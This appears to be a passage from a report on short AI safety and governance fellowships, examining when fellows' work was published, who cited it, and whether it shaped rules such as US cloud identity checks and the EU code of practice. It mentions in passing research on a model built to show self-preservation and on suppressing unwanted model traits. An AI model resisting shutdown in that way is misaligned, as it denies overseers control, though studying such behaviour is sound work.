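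The paper by Zhang and colleagues also shows how quickly a policy answer can go out of date. They first posted it in November 2025 and presented it at a conference in June 2026. The conference version covers at least seven developments from the four months or so after the fellowship. China updated its AI safety framework and its emergency guidelines in September, and its cybersecurity law in October. California and New York enacted laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. These changes mostly strengthened the authors' case, because they could point to growing international agreement, but one Chinese regulation could have made their main recommendation redundant.

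Jacob Schaal's project was in the governance track but was much more like a technical one. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), he had AI models score about 19,000 work tasks on four factors that might make them easier to automate, such as how much digital data exists about them. Scoring the tasks by hand would have taken far longer than eight weeks. The index ranked management, science and engineering as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

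Schaal could test the index as soon as it existed. It correlated at 0.72 with other researchers' earlier index, made with GPT-4 and human raters, and scores from different reasoning models correlated with one another at above 0.8. These tests are useful but limited. Each index accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, and AI models may agree because they have learned the same mistakes. Schaal wants the index to show which jobs are automatable in principle, regardless of what current AI can do, and economists will need years to find out whether it does.

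The table below shows when the main work on each project took place, as far as the public record allows.

| Project | Before the program | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) | Idea and probably most of the experiments | Discussion, publication, publicity | Paper already out |
| Access for evaluators (Charnock and colleagues) | Project planning | Research; EU code published | More evidence and co-authors; paper in January 2026 |
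| Emergency preparedness in China (Zhang and colleagues) | Project planning | Research | New laws added; paper in November 2025, conference in June 2026 |
| Automation index (Schaal) | Project planning | Research | Paper in October 2025 |

Only one of the four papers was public by the last day, and O'Brien had done most of the work on it beforehand. The other three came out between about seven weeks and five months later. These four cases don't show how often fellows finish, because all four projects led to a paper and most of the cohort's 30 fellows worked on something else.

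### The case for and against strategy in ten weeks

One argument against strategy projects in short programs is that they provide too little feedback. A fellow running experiments gets results between meetings with the supervisor, while a fellow with a strategy question relies on the supervisor's judgment, which is available for only an hour a week over ten weeks. O'Brien, who became a research manager at ERA after his fellowship, says he favors fast feedback and clear, falsifiable hypotheses. He could offer very little of either to someone asking whether the world should slow AI down.

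Newcomers may also lack context and spend weeks reaching an objection that experienced people already know. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship*, some past fellows started on what became their main project more than a month into a two-month program. The center accepts this because it runs the fellowship mainly to develop people's careers, but someone who needs a reliable answer by the end of the summer might not.

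The third complaint is that too few experienced people can supervise strategy work. This is plausible but harder to support. In 2023 the research organization PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. *Retrospective*, by Nora and Dusan, describes a shortage of mentors across the field. But PIBBSS covers experiments as well as theory, so the shortage isn't specific to strategy.

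Conceptual work, on the other hand, is cheap, since a strategy fellow needs little more than a laptop and people to talk to. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by a standard rule of thumb. An H100, a common AI chip, would need roughly 16,000 hours to do this at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, one model would cost about $32,000, more than twice ERA's current £10,000 stipend. The team trained several, relying on donated chips and a national computing cluster. EleutherAI's own paper on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, says such costs have long kept academic and nonprofit researchers away from this kind of work. Most technical fellows use existing models and spend far less.

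Conceptual fellows can also produce original work quickly. One PIBBSS fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks. Another, Martín Soto, looked for a decision-making procedure that met a list of desirable properties, found one that had many of them, and worked out which properties conflict. Gabriel Weil wrote a paper, since published, on using liability law to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. One mentor said a fellow sent pages of useful mathematical and philosophical insights every week and needed very little guidance.

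These successes came from unusually experienced people. The typical PIBBSS fellow that year was finishing a PhD or already had one, and one was an assistant professor of law. Nora and Dusan let a few fellows work without a mentor, but only when they liked the idea and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. They think this went well. One fellow with a conceptual project, on what it would mean for a user to be justified in trusting an AI system, submitted no written work.

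Most of the good examples also had a way to catch mistakes. Soto worked in mathematics, where a proof either holds or fails. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook replicated and extended an existing model of how alien civilizations might spread, and anyone replicating a model can compare their numbers with the original. Jia Yuan Loke examined past cases in which people had governed risky technologies themselves, so readers could check the history. None of these subjects is close to writing a rule for a regulator, but each fellow could test the argument against something other than a supervisor's opinion.

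The length of the program seems to matter less than the fellow's prior knowledge and the scope of the question. A newcomer who asks "What should humanity's AI strategy be?" will probably end the summer with a summary of other people's views. Someone who already knows the debate and tests one assumption in it could do useful work in ten weeks. Chris Leong began a 2025 project at ERA on wise AI advisors with that background, having already won a prize for work on automating wisdom and philosophy and led an earlier research project on the subject.

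### The Center on Long-Term Risk turns to experiments

The Center on Long-Term Risk had long worked on what it calls macrostrategy, roughly the strategy questions of this field applied to preventing extreme suffering. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* announced a "strategic shift" of most of the center's work to experimental AI safety research. The new topics included why AI models develop harmful personalities and how they behave in long interactions with each other. The center expected most fellows to work on these topics but left room for a few on macrostrategy.

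It also expected to make only two to four offers in 2025, and possibly none, down from 13 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, because it had few people available to mentor. It particularly wanted fellows who might join the staff, to build up its capacity in the new areas.

In its announcement, the center attributed the new fellowship to its new research priorities and referred applicants to a separate research agenda for the reasoning behind them. It didn't say that strategy questions work badly in eight weeks. An organization could make the same change because it thinks experiments will reduce suffering more, whatever their value as summer projects. The lack of mentors isn't evidence against strategy questions either, because it arose in a year when the center mainly wanted experimental fellows.

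A year later, *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)* gives a stronger hint. The center expects to take at most one macrostrategy fellow and wants someone who already knows its work. For experiments, it wants people with research experience, preferably with language models, but encourages applications from those less familiar with its ideas. This fits the view that strategy fellows need more context before they start.

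Experiments at the center have had at least one notable result. Daniel Tan, a former fellow, says he used the fellowship to develop the work that became inoculation prompting, a technique in which researchers ask a model for an unwanted trait during training so that it shows the trait less afterwards. He also began a long-term collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute and then joined the center's staff. But most of the seven published projects the center lists from past fellows are conceptual or historical, so fellows were finishing that kind of work before the change. The list leaves out projects that produced nothing.

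### What results by track could show

Settling the argument would require a program that runs both kinds of project to report how many fellows in each track finished and what came of their work. ERA is well placed to do this because it runs three tracks in the same building at the same time. Its alumni page gives the names and employers of 27 of its more than 200 former fellows, but not their tracks.

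ERA also features nine research projects by fellows from 2023 and 2024. Judging by their titles, four are technical, four are about policy or international agreements, and one, on making advanced AI safe in many languages, could be either. None is about a broad strategy question. This doesn't show that strategy fellows fail more often, because ERA chose these projects as highlights and doesn't say how many fellows tried each kind. If only one or two worked on strategy, they could easily be missing from a list of nine even if they did as well as the others.

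Even complete figures by track would be hard to interpret, because a project's track doesn't always match its research question. In summer 2025, Adam Dionne's project in the technical safety track was about safety frameworks for future AI companies, while May Dixit, in the technical governance track, studied a model built to show self-preservation. An analyst would first have to sort the projects by question. It would also help to know how much work each fellow had done before the fellowship, since otherwise *Deep Ignorance* would be counted as eight weeks' work.

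### Whether AI assistants change the comparison

AI tools could widen the gap, because they write code quickly and technical projects need a lot of it. Fellows in governance programs are using them too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), by a team in the summer 2026 cohort of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, describes using AI, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to sort literature, draft and edit text, and write code for charts. The team checked everything the AI produced, but doesn't report how much time the AI saved or how long the checking took.

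Schaal summarizes a 2023 controlled experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people did writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those who could use ChatGPT finished 0.8 standard deviations faster, and the quality of their work was 0.4 standard deviations higher. A strategy fellow writes at least as much as a technical one, so faster drafting should help both. But drafting takes only about a quarter of the research time in a plausible ten-week schedule, and the experiment's tasks were much simpler than a research report. Participants also used a much weaker AI system than fellows had in 2025 or 2026.

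None of this measures whether AI assistants shorten technical projects more than strategy ones. A fair test would give the tools to some technical and some strategy fellows, withhold them from others in each group, and compare the hours spent and the quality of the finished work. Quality would be the harder of the two to measure for strategy projects. The Center on Long-Term Risk listed AI-assisted strategy research among its priorities for 2025, and one of the questions it wanted fellows to study was how to verify that the results were good.

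## What gets published and what later research builds on it

A fellow's research can end up as an academic paper, an institute's report, a private memo, a response to a government consultation, an opinion article or a note that only the supervisor reads. Other researchers can easily find and cite some of these but will never see the rest, so counting papers leaves out part of what fellows produce.

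### Forms of output

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists 37 papers and reports, ten blog posts, seven pieces of policy advice and five opinion articles from those 15 months. The list combines the work of staff and visitors, so it doesn't show what fellows typically produce.

Academic papers are the easiest to cite, but they usually take the longest to appear because journals and conferences send them to reviewers. Many researchers avoid the wait by posting a draft online, as Zhang and colleagues did with their paper on China. An institute can publish its own reports and commentaries as soon as its editors approve them, which suits a summer program better.

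A policy memo is a few pages written for a particular official and normally sent privately. GovAI reports writing "a number of memos" for British policymakers in 2023, when the UK was preparing the first global AI Safety Summit, but none of them appears in its list of outputs.

A consultation response answers a government body that has published a draft or a set of questions and asked for comments. Six of GovAI's seven pieces of policy advice are consultation responses, and the other is a written statement to a US Senate forum. The form suits fellows because the government body has already narrowed the question and is certain to read the answer. But fellows can use it only if a deadline happens to fall during the fellowship.

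Opinion articles are quick to publish and reach people who wouldn't read a 40-page report, but they have little room for evidence. Unpublished notes include literature reviews, spreadsheets and short outlines. A supervisor may use one for years without anyone else knowing who wrote it.

The same research can produce several kinds of output at different speeds. At Cambridge in 2022, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied whether companies that make DNA to order can screen out requests for dangerous sequences. According to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), they had given a talk and written a policy briefing while their academic review paper was still in preparation. A search limited to papers that autumn would have missed the talk and the briefing.

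### Why some useful work stays private

The reader of a fellow's memo may want it kept private. An official weighing an unannounced decision can use a frank memo but would not want it published online. The fellow may also be franker in private about which agency is likely to get something wrong.

Some research could be dangerous to publish. People in this field use "infohazard" to mean information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, such as a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard. A fellow who finds a weakness might reasonably tell only those who can fix it.

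Other work becomes part of someone else's publication, sometimes before the public can read the original. In the autumn of 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) adapted a table from a forthcoming work by Thurnherr and credited another idea to a brief that the nonprofit The Future Society had not yet released. Readers can see this kind of contribution in the acknowledgements, but authors don't always include them.

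A more ordinary reason for not publishing is that the fellow runs out of time. A fellow whose draft needs another 40 hours of revision on the last day has to fit that work around a new job, and the new employer may want to approve anything its staff publish. Some programs accept this. Will Aldred, who compiled the list of Cambridge's 2022 talks, explained that the program aimed more to prepare fellows for later careers than to have a direct impact through their summer's work.

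Some projects also go unpublished because they went badly. Outsiders can't tell an abandoned draft from a valuable confidential memo, so a missing publication is weak evidence about the quality of a fellow's work.

### The twelve IAPS fellows of 2024

IAPS described the projects of all twelve fellows in its first cohort, which finished in October 2024 after three months. This makes it possible to look for what each one published, whereas most accounts of fellows' publications start from a program's favorite examples.

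The table below combines those descriptions with one web search for each of five projects, covering six fellows. The other six are marked "unchecked" because the search did not cover them, and they may or may not have published.

| Fellow | Project | Public output | Time after the program | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumaya Nur Adan | International network of AI safety institutes | Commentary | About seven weeks at most | Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo, IAPS staff |
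| Christopher Covino | Industry self-regulation; recommendations to US bodies | Opinion article; recommendations unchecked | Probably before the end | None |
| Rida Fayyaz | Safeguards for AI agents | Report, matched by subject and author | About six months | Kraprayoon as lead author |
| Jamie Bernardi | Early access to AI for cyber defenders | None found | | |
| Christian Chung and Romeo Dean | Detecting AI development under international treaties; Chung also worked on federal procurement | None found | | |
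| Tao Burga | Control mechanisms built into AI chips; the comparison between AI and nuclear technology | Unchecked; IAPS reports a paper and a literature review | | Center for a New American Security |
| Vinay Hiremath | Auditing how people use AI | Unchecked | | |
| Amin Oueslati | EU Code of Practice | Unchecked | | |
| Jonathan Schmidt | EU Code of Practice | Unchecked | | |
| Ulysse Richard | Confidence-building measures between states | Unchecked | | |
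| Tereza Zoumpalova | Civil society consultation before the Paris AI summit | Unchecked | | |

The search covered six of the twelve fellows in the cohort and found public work by three of them. At least three of the twelve therefore have public work, or four if one accepts IAPS's word for Burga's paper. The number could be much higher. A single search can easily miss a paper whose title changed between the program and publication, as Charnock's did at ERA, or one with a different first author.

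The minimum also depends on what counts as a fellow's output. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* covers a subject close to Bernardi's, but that alone isn't enough to credit him with it. Oueslati and Schmidt worked on the European code through The Future Society, so some of their writing could have appeared under the organization's name. Zoumpalova's job was to run a consultation, and its most useful product may have been the answers other people submitted.

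Adan's commentary came out quickly because she and her co-authors wrote it for a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. This was to be the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several governments had agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul that May, but it had no secretariat and no formal rules about who could join when Adan and her co-authors were writing.

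They proposed three grades of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety would be associate members, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and others could be observers and advise on particular projects. The network could include China without making it a full member, by admitting its government as an associate or choosing individual Chinese institutions as observers.

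Some companies let the British and American institutes test models before release. In the commentary, Adan and colleagues also advised against extending this to the whole network, because sharing sensitive technical details with more countries could make leaks more likely, and companies might stop cooperating.

This work suited a short project because it had a known reader and a set date, and needed no new data. Adan also had a head start, since IAPS had already studied which Chinese institutions might work with foreign ones, and GovAI had published her 2023 blog post on including the Global South in AI governance. A newcomer working alone might not have finished in time for the meeting.

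Covino alone wrote the opinion article, *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis. He suggests regulating AI developers the way the United States regulates its electricity grid. After the 2003 blackouts, Congress let an industry association write and enforce reliability standards, with a federal commission to approve them and request new ones. Covino thinks the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum could grow into a similar body. He expects AI companies to prefer no rules and concedes that self-policing could lead to weak ones, so he wants strong government oversight.

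The article's text is undated, but it seems to have appeared during the program. It introduces Covino as an IAPS fellow, and it mentions that California's AI bill SB 1047 had been heavily amended but not that the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Covino may have spent more time on his recommendations to the Department of Homeland Security's AI board and his recommendations on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, than on the article, which is only a few pages long.

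The third output is IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a guide published on 17 April 2025 to managing AI systems that pursue goals with little step-by-step instruction. Fayyaz spent the fellowship classifying safeguards for such systems and co-wrote the guide, so it very likely grew out of that project. This is an inference, because IAPS doesn't mention the guide in its description of the cohort.

These delays are similar to those of most 2025 ERA papers, but only published papers have a measurable delay. If another member of the cohort published after two years or is still revising, the average would be longer than in these cases.

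### The Cambridge fellows of 2022 who worked on AI

The most complete record from Cambridge is of talks. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, which Aldred posted on 24 September 2022, sorts the fellows' presentations by subject and marks those with no recording online. Aldred put six under AI. Peter Rautenbach's presentation, listed under nuclear risk, and Jim Buhler's, listed under miscellaneous subjects, also belong there.

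| Fellow | Project | Recording online | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Davies | Surprising ways in which neural networks generalize | Yes | Lauro Langosco |
| Pranav Gade | Infrastructure for advanced machine learning | No | Jeffrey Ladish |
| Tim Farrelly | An "empathy mechanism" for AI agents | Yes | Ivana Dusparic, Tim Franzmeyer, Christian Schroeder de Witt |
| Somsubhro Bagchi | How developers and users of large models should share duties under the EU AI Act | No | Risto Uuk |
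| Catherine Brewer | AI and government surveillance | Yes | Cecil Abungu |
| Yilin Huang | Industry-led safety practices in other technologies | Yes | Claire Boine |
| Peter Rautenbach | Machine learning in nuclear command | Yes | Haydn Belfield |
| Jim Buhler | Cooperation and conflict between AI systems | No | Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and a third, anonymous supervisor |

Five of the eight presenters had a public recording of their talk by 24 September, 19 days after the symposium. Each presented their project alone, so the talks have no co-authors.

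This count comes from Aldred's list, which names 21 fellows. The Cambridge cohort numbered 24 in that summer's joint survey, so there may have been other AI projects. The count also leaves out any papers the eight may have published later, and a recorded talk doesn't show that the speaker wrote anything up. The five out of eight here isn't comparable with the three out of twelve at IAPS, because a ten-minute video takes much less work than a report.

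Aldred attributes the missing talks to "infohazards or other reasons" but doesn't say which reason applies to which talk. Gade's project could be an infohazard, since details of the systems that run advanced AI could help an attacker. Bagchi's talk on complying with a European law seems unlikely to be dangerous. It may be missing because the recording failed or he didn't want to be on YouTube, for example.

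CSER's researchers supervised and described two of these projects. Rautenbach wrote a report on the risks of nuclear powers using machine learning in their early-warning systems. Such systems can already raise false alarms, and he argued that flaws in machine learning could make false alarms more likely in ways operators would struggle to notice. He recommended updating nuclear policy, funding more research and training operators in the limits of the technology. CSER's researchers thought others could build on the report.

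Brewer took on much more. She used past technologies to predict how AI would change state surveillance around the world over the next 15 years, weighed its harms and benefits, and asked whether better technology could reduce the conflict between surveillance and privacy. CSER refers readers to her talk and mentions no written output. She may still have written something, but the lack of a listed paper might be expected after ten weeks on three tasks that could each fill a summer.

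A recording is much less useful to later researchers than a document, because they can't search it for a phrase and few would cite one in a paper. If a program wants others to build on its fellows' work, even a four-page summary beside each video would help.

### Who has cited fellows' work

Citation is the first and weakest of the four levels of evidence for influence. It shows that another author knew of the work and found it relevant enough to mention. One has to read the citing passage to learn whether that author adopts the work's argument, disagrees with it or lists it as background reading.

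Neither IAPS's account of its 2024 fellows nor GovAI's annual reports give citation counts for fellows' work. Anyone using such counts would still need to exclude self-citations and adjust for age, since a paper from 2022 has had three more years to collect citations than one from 2025.

The commentary by Adan and colleagues has the clearest citation by another researcher. The citation is in a later paper on what the British and American institutes should share with the international network, a question the commentary had also discussed. One sentence in the paper's review of earlier work fairly describes the commentary as being about the network's structure and priorities. That sentence doesn't adopt or dispute the three grades of membership or any other recommendation, and it gives no reason to think the later paper would have been different without Adan's project.

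*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cites the guide to AI agents in a footnote on a page about governing agents. The citation came only months after the guide's publication. The footnote alone doesn't show whether ITU used the guide's argument or was pointing readers to a general introduction. The guide is meant as an accessible overview of a young field, and authors often cite overviews as introductions.

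A count of citations to former fellows could easily include work unrelated to their fellowships. The next footnote in the ITU report, for example, cites a paper by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and others. Ezell was a fellow at Cambridge in 2022, but his project that summer was about how to govern activities in outer space, which has nothing to do with the paper's subject.

Covino's article may never collect academic citations, even if it influences policy. It is written for people who write American laws, and congressional staff rarely publish a list of what they have read. For work like his, looking for the electricity-grid model in a bill would make more sense than counting citations.

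GovAI's papers are harder to trace to fellows. GovAI's report for 2025 includes *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, which forecasts how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds up to 2028. Regulators who set rules by such thresholds could use the forecast to estimate how many models a rule would cover. Manning is on GovAI's staff. In the report, GovAI credits the paper to "our researchers" and doesn't say whether Kumar was a fellow when he worked on it. Until Kumar or GovAI confirms that he was, the paper's citations shouldn't count toward a fellowship's influence.

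GovAI's list of outputs for 2025 has 36 entries, 28 of them papers and reports, and doesn't mark any as a fellow's work. GovAI gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in one place and 81 in another. Even if fellows had written all 36, there would be fewer than one output for every two fellows. That ratio is a poor measure of how many fellows publish, because the list mainly records the work of GovAI's own researchers, and fellows often publish elsewhere or the following year. GovAI's previous list had a single entry for a whole round of fellows, the blog post summarizing their projects.

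### How much a senior co-author or a host institute explains

A well-known co-author helps a fellow's paper in several ways that are hard to separate. The co-author may improve the research, which is a good reason for others to cite it. But people also look up an established researcher's recent work, and the researcher can send the paper to contacts who would ignore an email from a stranger.

The passage that cites Adan's commentary fits this explanation, because the sentence after the citation describes another paper on AI safety institutes, led by her co-author Araujo. Anyone who had read his work would probably have found hers too. An identical commentary by Adan alone, on a personal website, would have had much less chance of being noticed, though this doesn't make the citation undeserved.

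A host institute's connections can also affect who cites its research. The ITU had commissioned IAPS to work on a platform for governments to share knowledge about AI safety policy, and IAPS said Adan would continue that work after her fellowship. So the ITU already knew the institute when it cited the guide by Kraprayoon, Fayyaz and their colleagues. ITU staff may have found the guide independently, but the citation is weaker evidence of wide reach than one from an organization with no connection to IAPS.

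However, a citation that names only the senior author can obscure the fellow's contribution. The ITU footnote names only Kraprayoon, so a reader searching for citations of Fayyaz to see whether the summer fellowship had led to anything could miss it.

Papers with many authors make the problem worse. GovAI reports that witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of Congress, and that an international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. The paper has 24 authors, led by Markus Anderljung, who now directs GovAI's policy and research. If one of the 24 had been a fellow, that person would be credited with all of those citations, however small their contribution. Statements of each author's contribution would help, but many policy reports don't include them.

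A rough way to estimate the fellow's contribution is to compare papers from the same institute and year, on similar subjects, with and without a fellow among the authors. Suppose staff papers average 20 citations after two years and papers by staff and fellows together average 22. Most of those 22 citations would probably have come without the fellows, unless the staff wouldn't have had time to write the papers themselves. That could be the fellows' most important effect, but this comparison can't measure it. To find out, someone would have to ask Guest and Araujo whether they would have written about the San Francisco meeting without Adan.

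Programs also have to agree on which of them gets credit for a fellow's work. Bernardi was a seasonal fellow at GovAI before joining IAPS, so both institutes could list his later papers among their results. Adding the two lists would count those papers twice.

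## Whether fellows' reports shaped regulation

Several fellows have worked on laws, rules and codes while officials were still writing them. Some of that work got close to the people making the decisions. The public evidence doesn't show that any of it changed the result, though such influence is hard to prove even when it is real.

### How to test a claim of influence

Citing the report or consulting its author, the first of the four levels, shows that the report reached someone who could use it. Sending a comment to an open consultation isn't enough, because anyone can send one and officials may ignore it.

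At the second level, a specific element of the report reappears in the decision. How much this proves depends on how unusual the element is. If a fellow recommends more transparency and a regulator then requires it, dozens of other people probably recommended it too. But if the fellow in the invented project on AI incidents proposes that companies report near misses within nine days, and the rule sets the same deadline, coincidence is much less likely.

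The third level is testimony from someone who took part in the decision and has no stake in the report. An official who drafted the rule would qualify, but the fellow, the supervisor, the program and its funders would not, however honest they are.

The fourth level is a reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. This depends on what officials would have decided without the report, and on whether the author would have written it without the fellowship. If the author would have written it anyway, the program deserves no credit for the report, even if it changed a law.

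Political scientists use process tracing to test claims that a report shaped regulation. They break the claim into steps and check each one against documents, dates and interviews. For a fellow's report, the steps are roughly that the fellow finished it before officials had settled the question, someone involved in drafting the regulation read it, the draft then changed, and the change matched the report better than it matched anyone else's advice.

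Some of these checks can only rule out a claim that a report influenced a decision. A report that appeared after the decision can't have caused it, but appearing earlier proves very little, since most earlier reports had no effect. Political scientists call this a hoop test. An email in which an official pastes a fellow's paragraph into the draft would be a "smoking gun" that nearly settles the matter, but not finding one means little because few such emails ever become public.

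Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use research, distinguished between using it to decide and using it to think. Officials seldom do what a study recommends. More often, research slowly changes how they see a problem. The four levels suit the first kind of use much better, because the second may leave no clause to compare with the report and no official who remembers reading it.

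Weiss's point limits the test, but people can also use it to claim influence without evidence. One can still check some of these claims, for example by looking for a term or distinction that officials started using after the report appeared and that few people had used before.

### A worked example: identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, much as banks must under "know your customer" rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). According to the bureau's announcement, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to collect identifying information from customers. Another part of the rule, in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, covers reports to the government about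 the training of large AI models.

Stephen Zekany, a GovAI summer research fellow, co-wrote a paper on the same subject. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies and other firms that supply computing power should help governments enforce rules on AI. According to a footnote, Zekany did his work on the paper during his fellowship. He is listed fifth of eight authors, who appear roughly in order of contribution, and is one of seven primary authors.

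They describe four jobs for compute providers: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records of who uses how much computing power, verifying what customers do with it, and cutting off those who break the rules. Providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. With these, they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing power the job has used, without reading the customer's data or code. They couldn't yet check finer details, such as which data the model was trained on.

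The first step in tracing any influence is to put the events in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | President Trump orders the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers |
| 24 September 2021 | The department publishes a first notice on the subject |
| September 2023 | The press reports that the White House may add cloud reporting to an order on AI |
| October 2023 | Egan and Heim publish a paper proposing customer checks |
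| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the order on AI |
| 29 January 2024 | The department publishes the proposed rule |
| March 2024 | Heim, Fist, Zekany and their colleagues publish their paper |

The paper with Zekany came out at least a month after the proposed rule, so it fails the hoop test. A draft could have circulated earlier, since Zekany was presumably at GovAI in the summer of 2023, a few months before President Biden signed the order, but a claim that the draft had an effect would need evidence of who received it. The documents show influence in the opposite direction, since Heim and colleagues use the 2023 order as their case study and discuss how the government could build on it.

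There is a stronger case that the October paper shaped regulation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the Commerce Department require providers to identify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report customers who look risky. Judging by the title page, it isn't a fellow's report, since Egan was at Harvard's Kennedy School and Heim was on GovAI's staff. It is still worth testing because it came out just before the order.

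Egan and Heim's paper came out only shortly before the final order. About a month before the paper, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* had described a draft provision that would direct the Commerce Department to write rules on reporting customers who bought computing power above a threshold. The draft order therefore already contained the paper's central proposal.

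Heim and Egan sent the government a comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, but it builds on requirements that were already in the order. Sending a comment isn't enough to reach the first level, but this one would count if the department cited it or called Heim and Egan in to discuss it.

At the second level, the proposed rule has two tiers, as Egan and Heim suggested, but an official who followed the 2021 and 2023 orders would have arrived at two tiers without reading their paper. Egan and Heim suggested light checks on all cloud customers and much closer ones on those training the most powerful models. The proposed rule combines general identity checks with extra reporting on large training runs. The 2021 order had already called for the general checks, and the 2023 order added the reporting.

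More distinctive suggestions would be better evidence of influence. Egan and Heim also proposed considering cash rewards for whistleblowers, as in finance, and creating a new unit for AI regulation inside the Commerce Department. None of the proposed rule's eleven sections is devoted to either idea.

For the third level, the closest thing to an outside account is Semafor's article, which is based on people familiar with the order. Semafor names Microsoft, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation as advocates of customer checks and doesn't mention GovAI. A journalist's list doesn't rule out other influences, but no one in the article credits either paper.

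The decision would probably have been the same without them. The Department of Commerce had been under orders to propose identity checks since January 2021, and its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) shows that it had started work by that September. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other researchers with proposing the idea earlier, and they recommended using the 2021 order to carry it out.

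So Zekany's paper doesn't reach even the first level for the proposed rule. Egan and Heim's paper shares some elements with the rule, but they are too common to be strong evidence of influence.

A case that GovAI influenced how people thought about the problem would have to start with its staff. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, had already called for compute providers to check their customers. Its five signatories included Heim, his GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. By the time of Semafor's article, OpenAI was among the companies promoting such checks. The response may have helped spread the idea, or OpenAI's staff may have reached it independently, but it was in circulation before the paper with Zekany came out.

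That paper could still have affected what came next. The 2023 order covers record-keeping on foreign customers, and the paper's main addition is to extend it to American ones, so a final rule that covered both would be worth comparing with the paper. But the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. In 2026 IAPS was still recommending that the bureau publish a rule on cloud computing, this time to deal with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

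GovAI can point to one event where the paper reached an outside audience. In May 2024 it discussed the paper and a related one at an event held with Chatham House, a London policy institute, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In its account of that year's policy work, GovAI doesn't claim any effect on the American rule.

### Drafting from inside: the EU's code of practice

Two 2024 IAPS fellows, Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt, worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025 and took effect. They did their projects at The Future Society, which took part in the drafting.

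Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to two of the code's working groups, one on identifying and assessing risks and the other on reducing them. Schmidt analyzed drafts of the code, especially the proposed duties for companies to keep monitoring a model after release. These projects were well chosen for a short program because the text had a deadline, the drafters had asked for comments, and The Future Society gave the fellows access to the drafting process that an unknown researcher would have lacked.

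Oueslati's work probably reaches the first level, since his organization took part in the process and he led its contribution on those subjects. The credit belongs mostly to The Future Society, which could have assigned someone else to the work if he hadn't been there. The case for Schmidt's work is weaker, because IAPS says only that he analyzed the drafts. His analysis may have gone into a submission or stayed inside the organization.

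Reaching the second level would require comparing The Future Society's submission with the drafts from before and after it. Comparing the submission only with the final code could mislead, because any matching wording might already have been in the earlier draft.

For example, the final code calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. A fellow's proposal of 20 days would be good evidence of influence if the previous draft gave no number, but if that draft already said 20, the fellow would only have agreed with it. IAPS doesn't name any clause, number or phrase that came from either fellow, and it quotes no one who drafted the code.

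The dates also make it hard to tell how much of the work was part of the fellowship. The program ended in October 2024, and the European Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November. Schmidt may have stayed on after the program ended, or IAPS may have combined his fellowship with the job he took at The Future Society afterwards. Oueslati also joined the staff, to represent the organization in the same two working groups. If either man changed the code, he probably did so mainly as an employee.

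There are many other possible explanations. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in the drafting, a role with far more control over the text than commenters have. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research center on the scope of the AI Act. Companies, academics and other nonprofits also commented, and many of them would have asked for better risk assessment. An interview with a vice-chair could help separate these influences, though Anderljung wouldn't be an independent witness to the effect of GovAI's writing.

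### Answering a consultation: NIST's draft guidance

As an IAPS fellow, Christopher Covino developed recommendations on AI 800-1, draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST on how developers can manage the risk of people misusing powerful AI models. He also wrote recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security's AI board and on the Secure AI Act, a Senate bill about tracking security flaws in AI systems.

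NIST was an obvious reader for Covino's project, and it published a revised draft of AI 800-1 in January 2025, three months after the fellowship. The project's influence should therefore be easy to test. Someone with a copy of his recommendations could check whether each was already in the first draft, new in the second, or missing from both, and then ask NIST about the new ones.

But IAPS reports only that he "developed" the recommendations. It doesn't say whether he sent them to NIST, whether they went out under his name or the institute's, or whether anyone replied. So the case doesn't reach the first level for any of his three targets.

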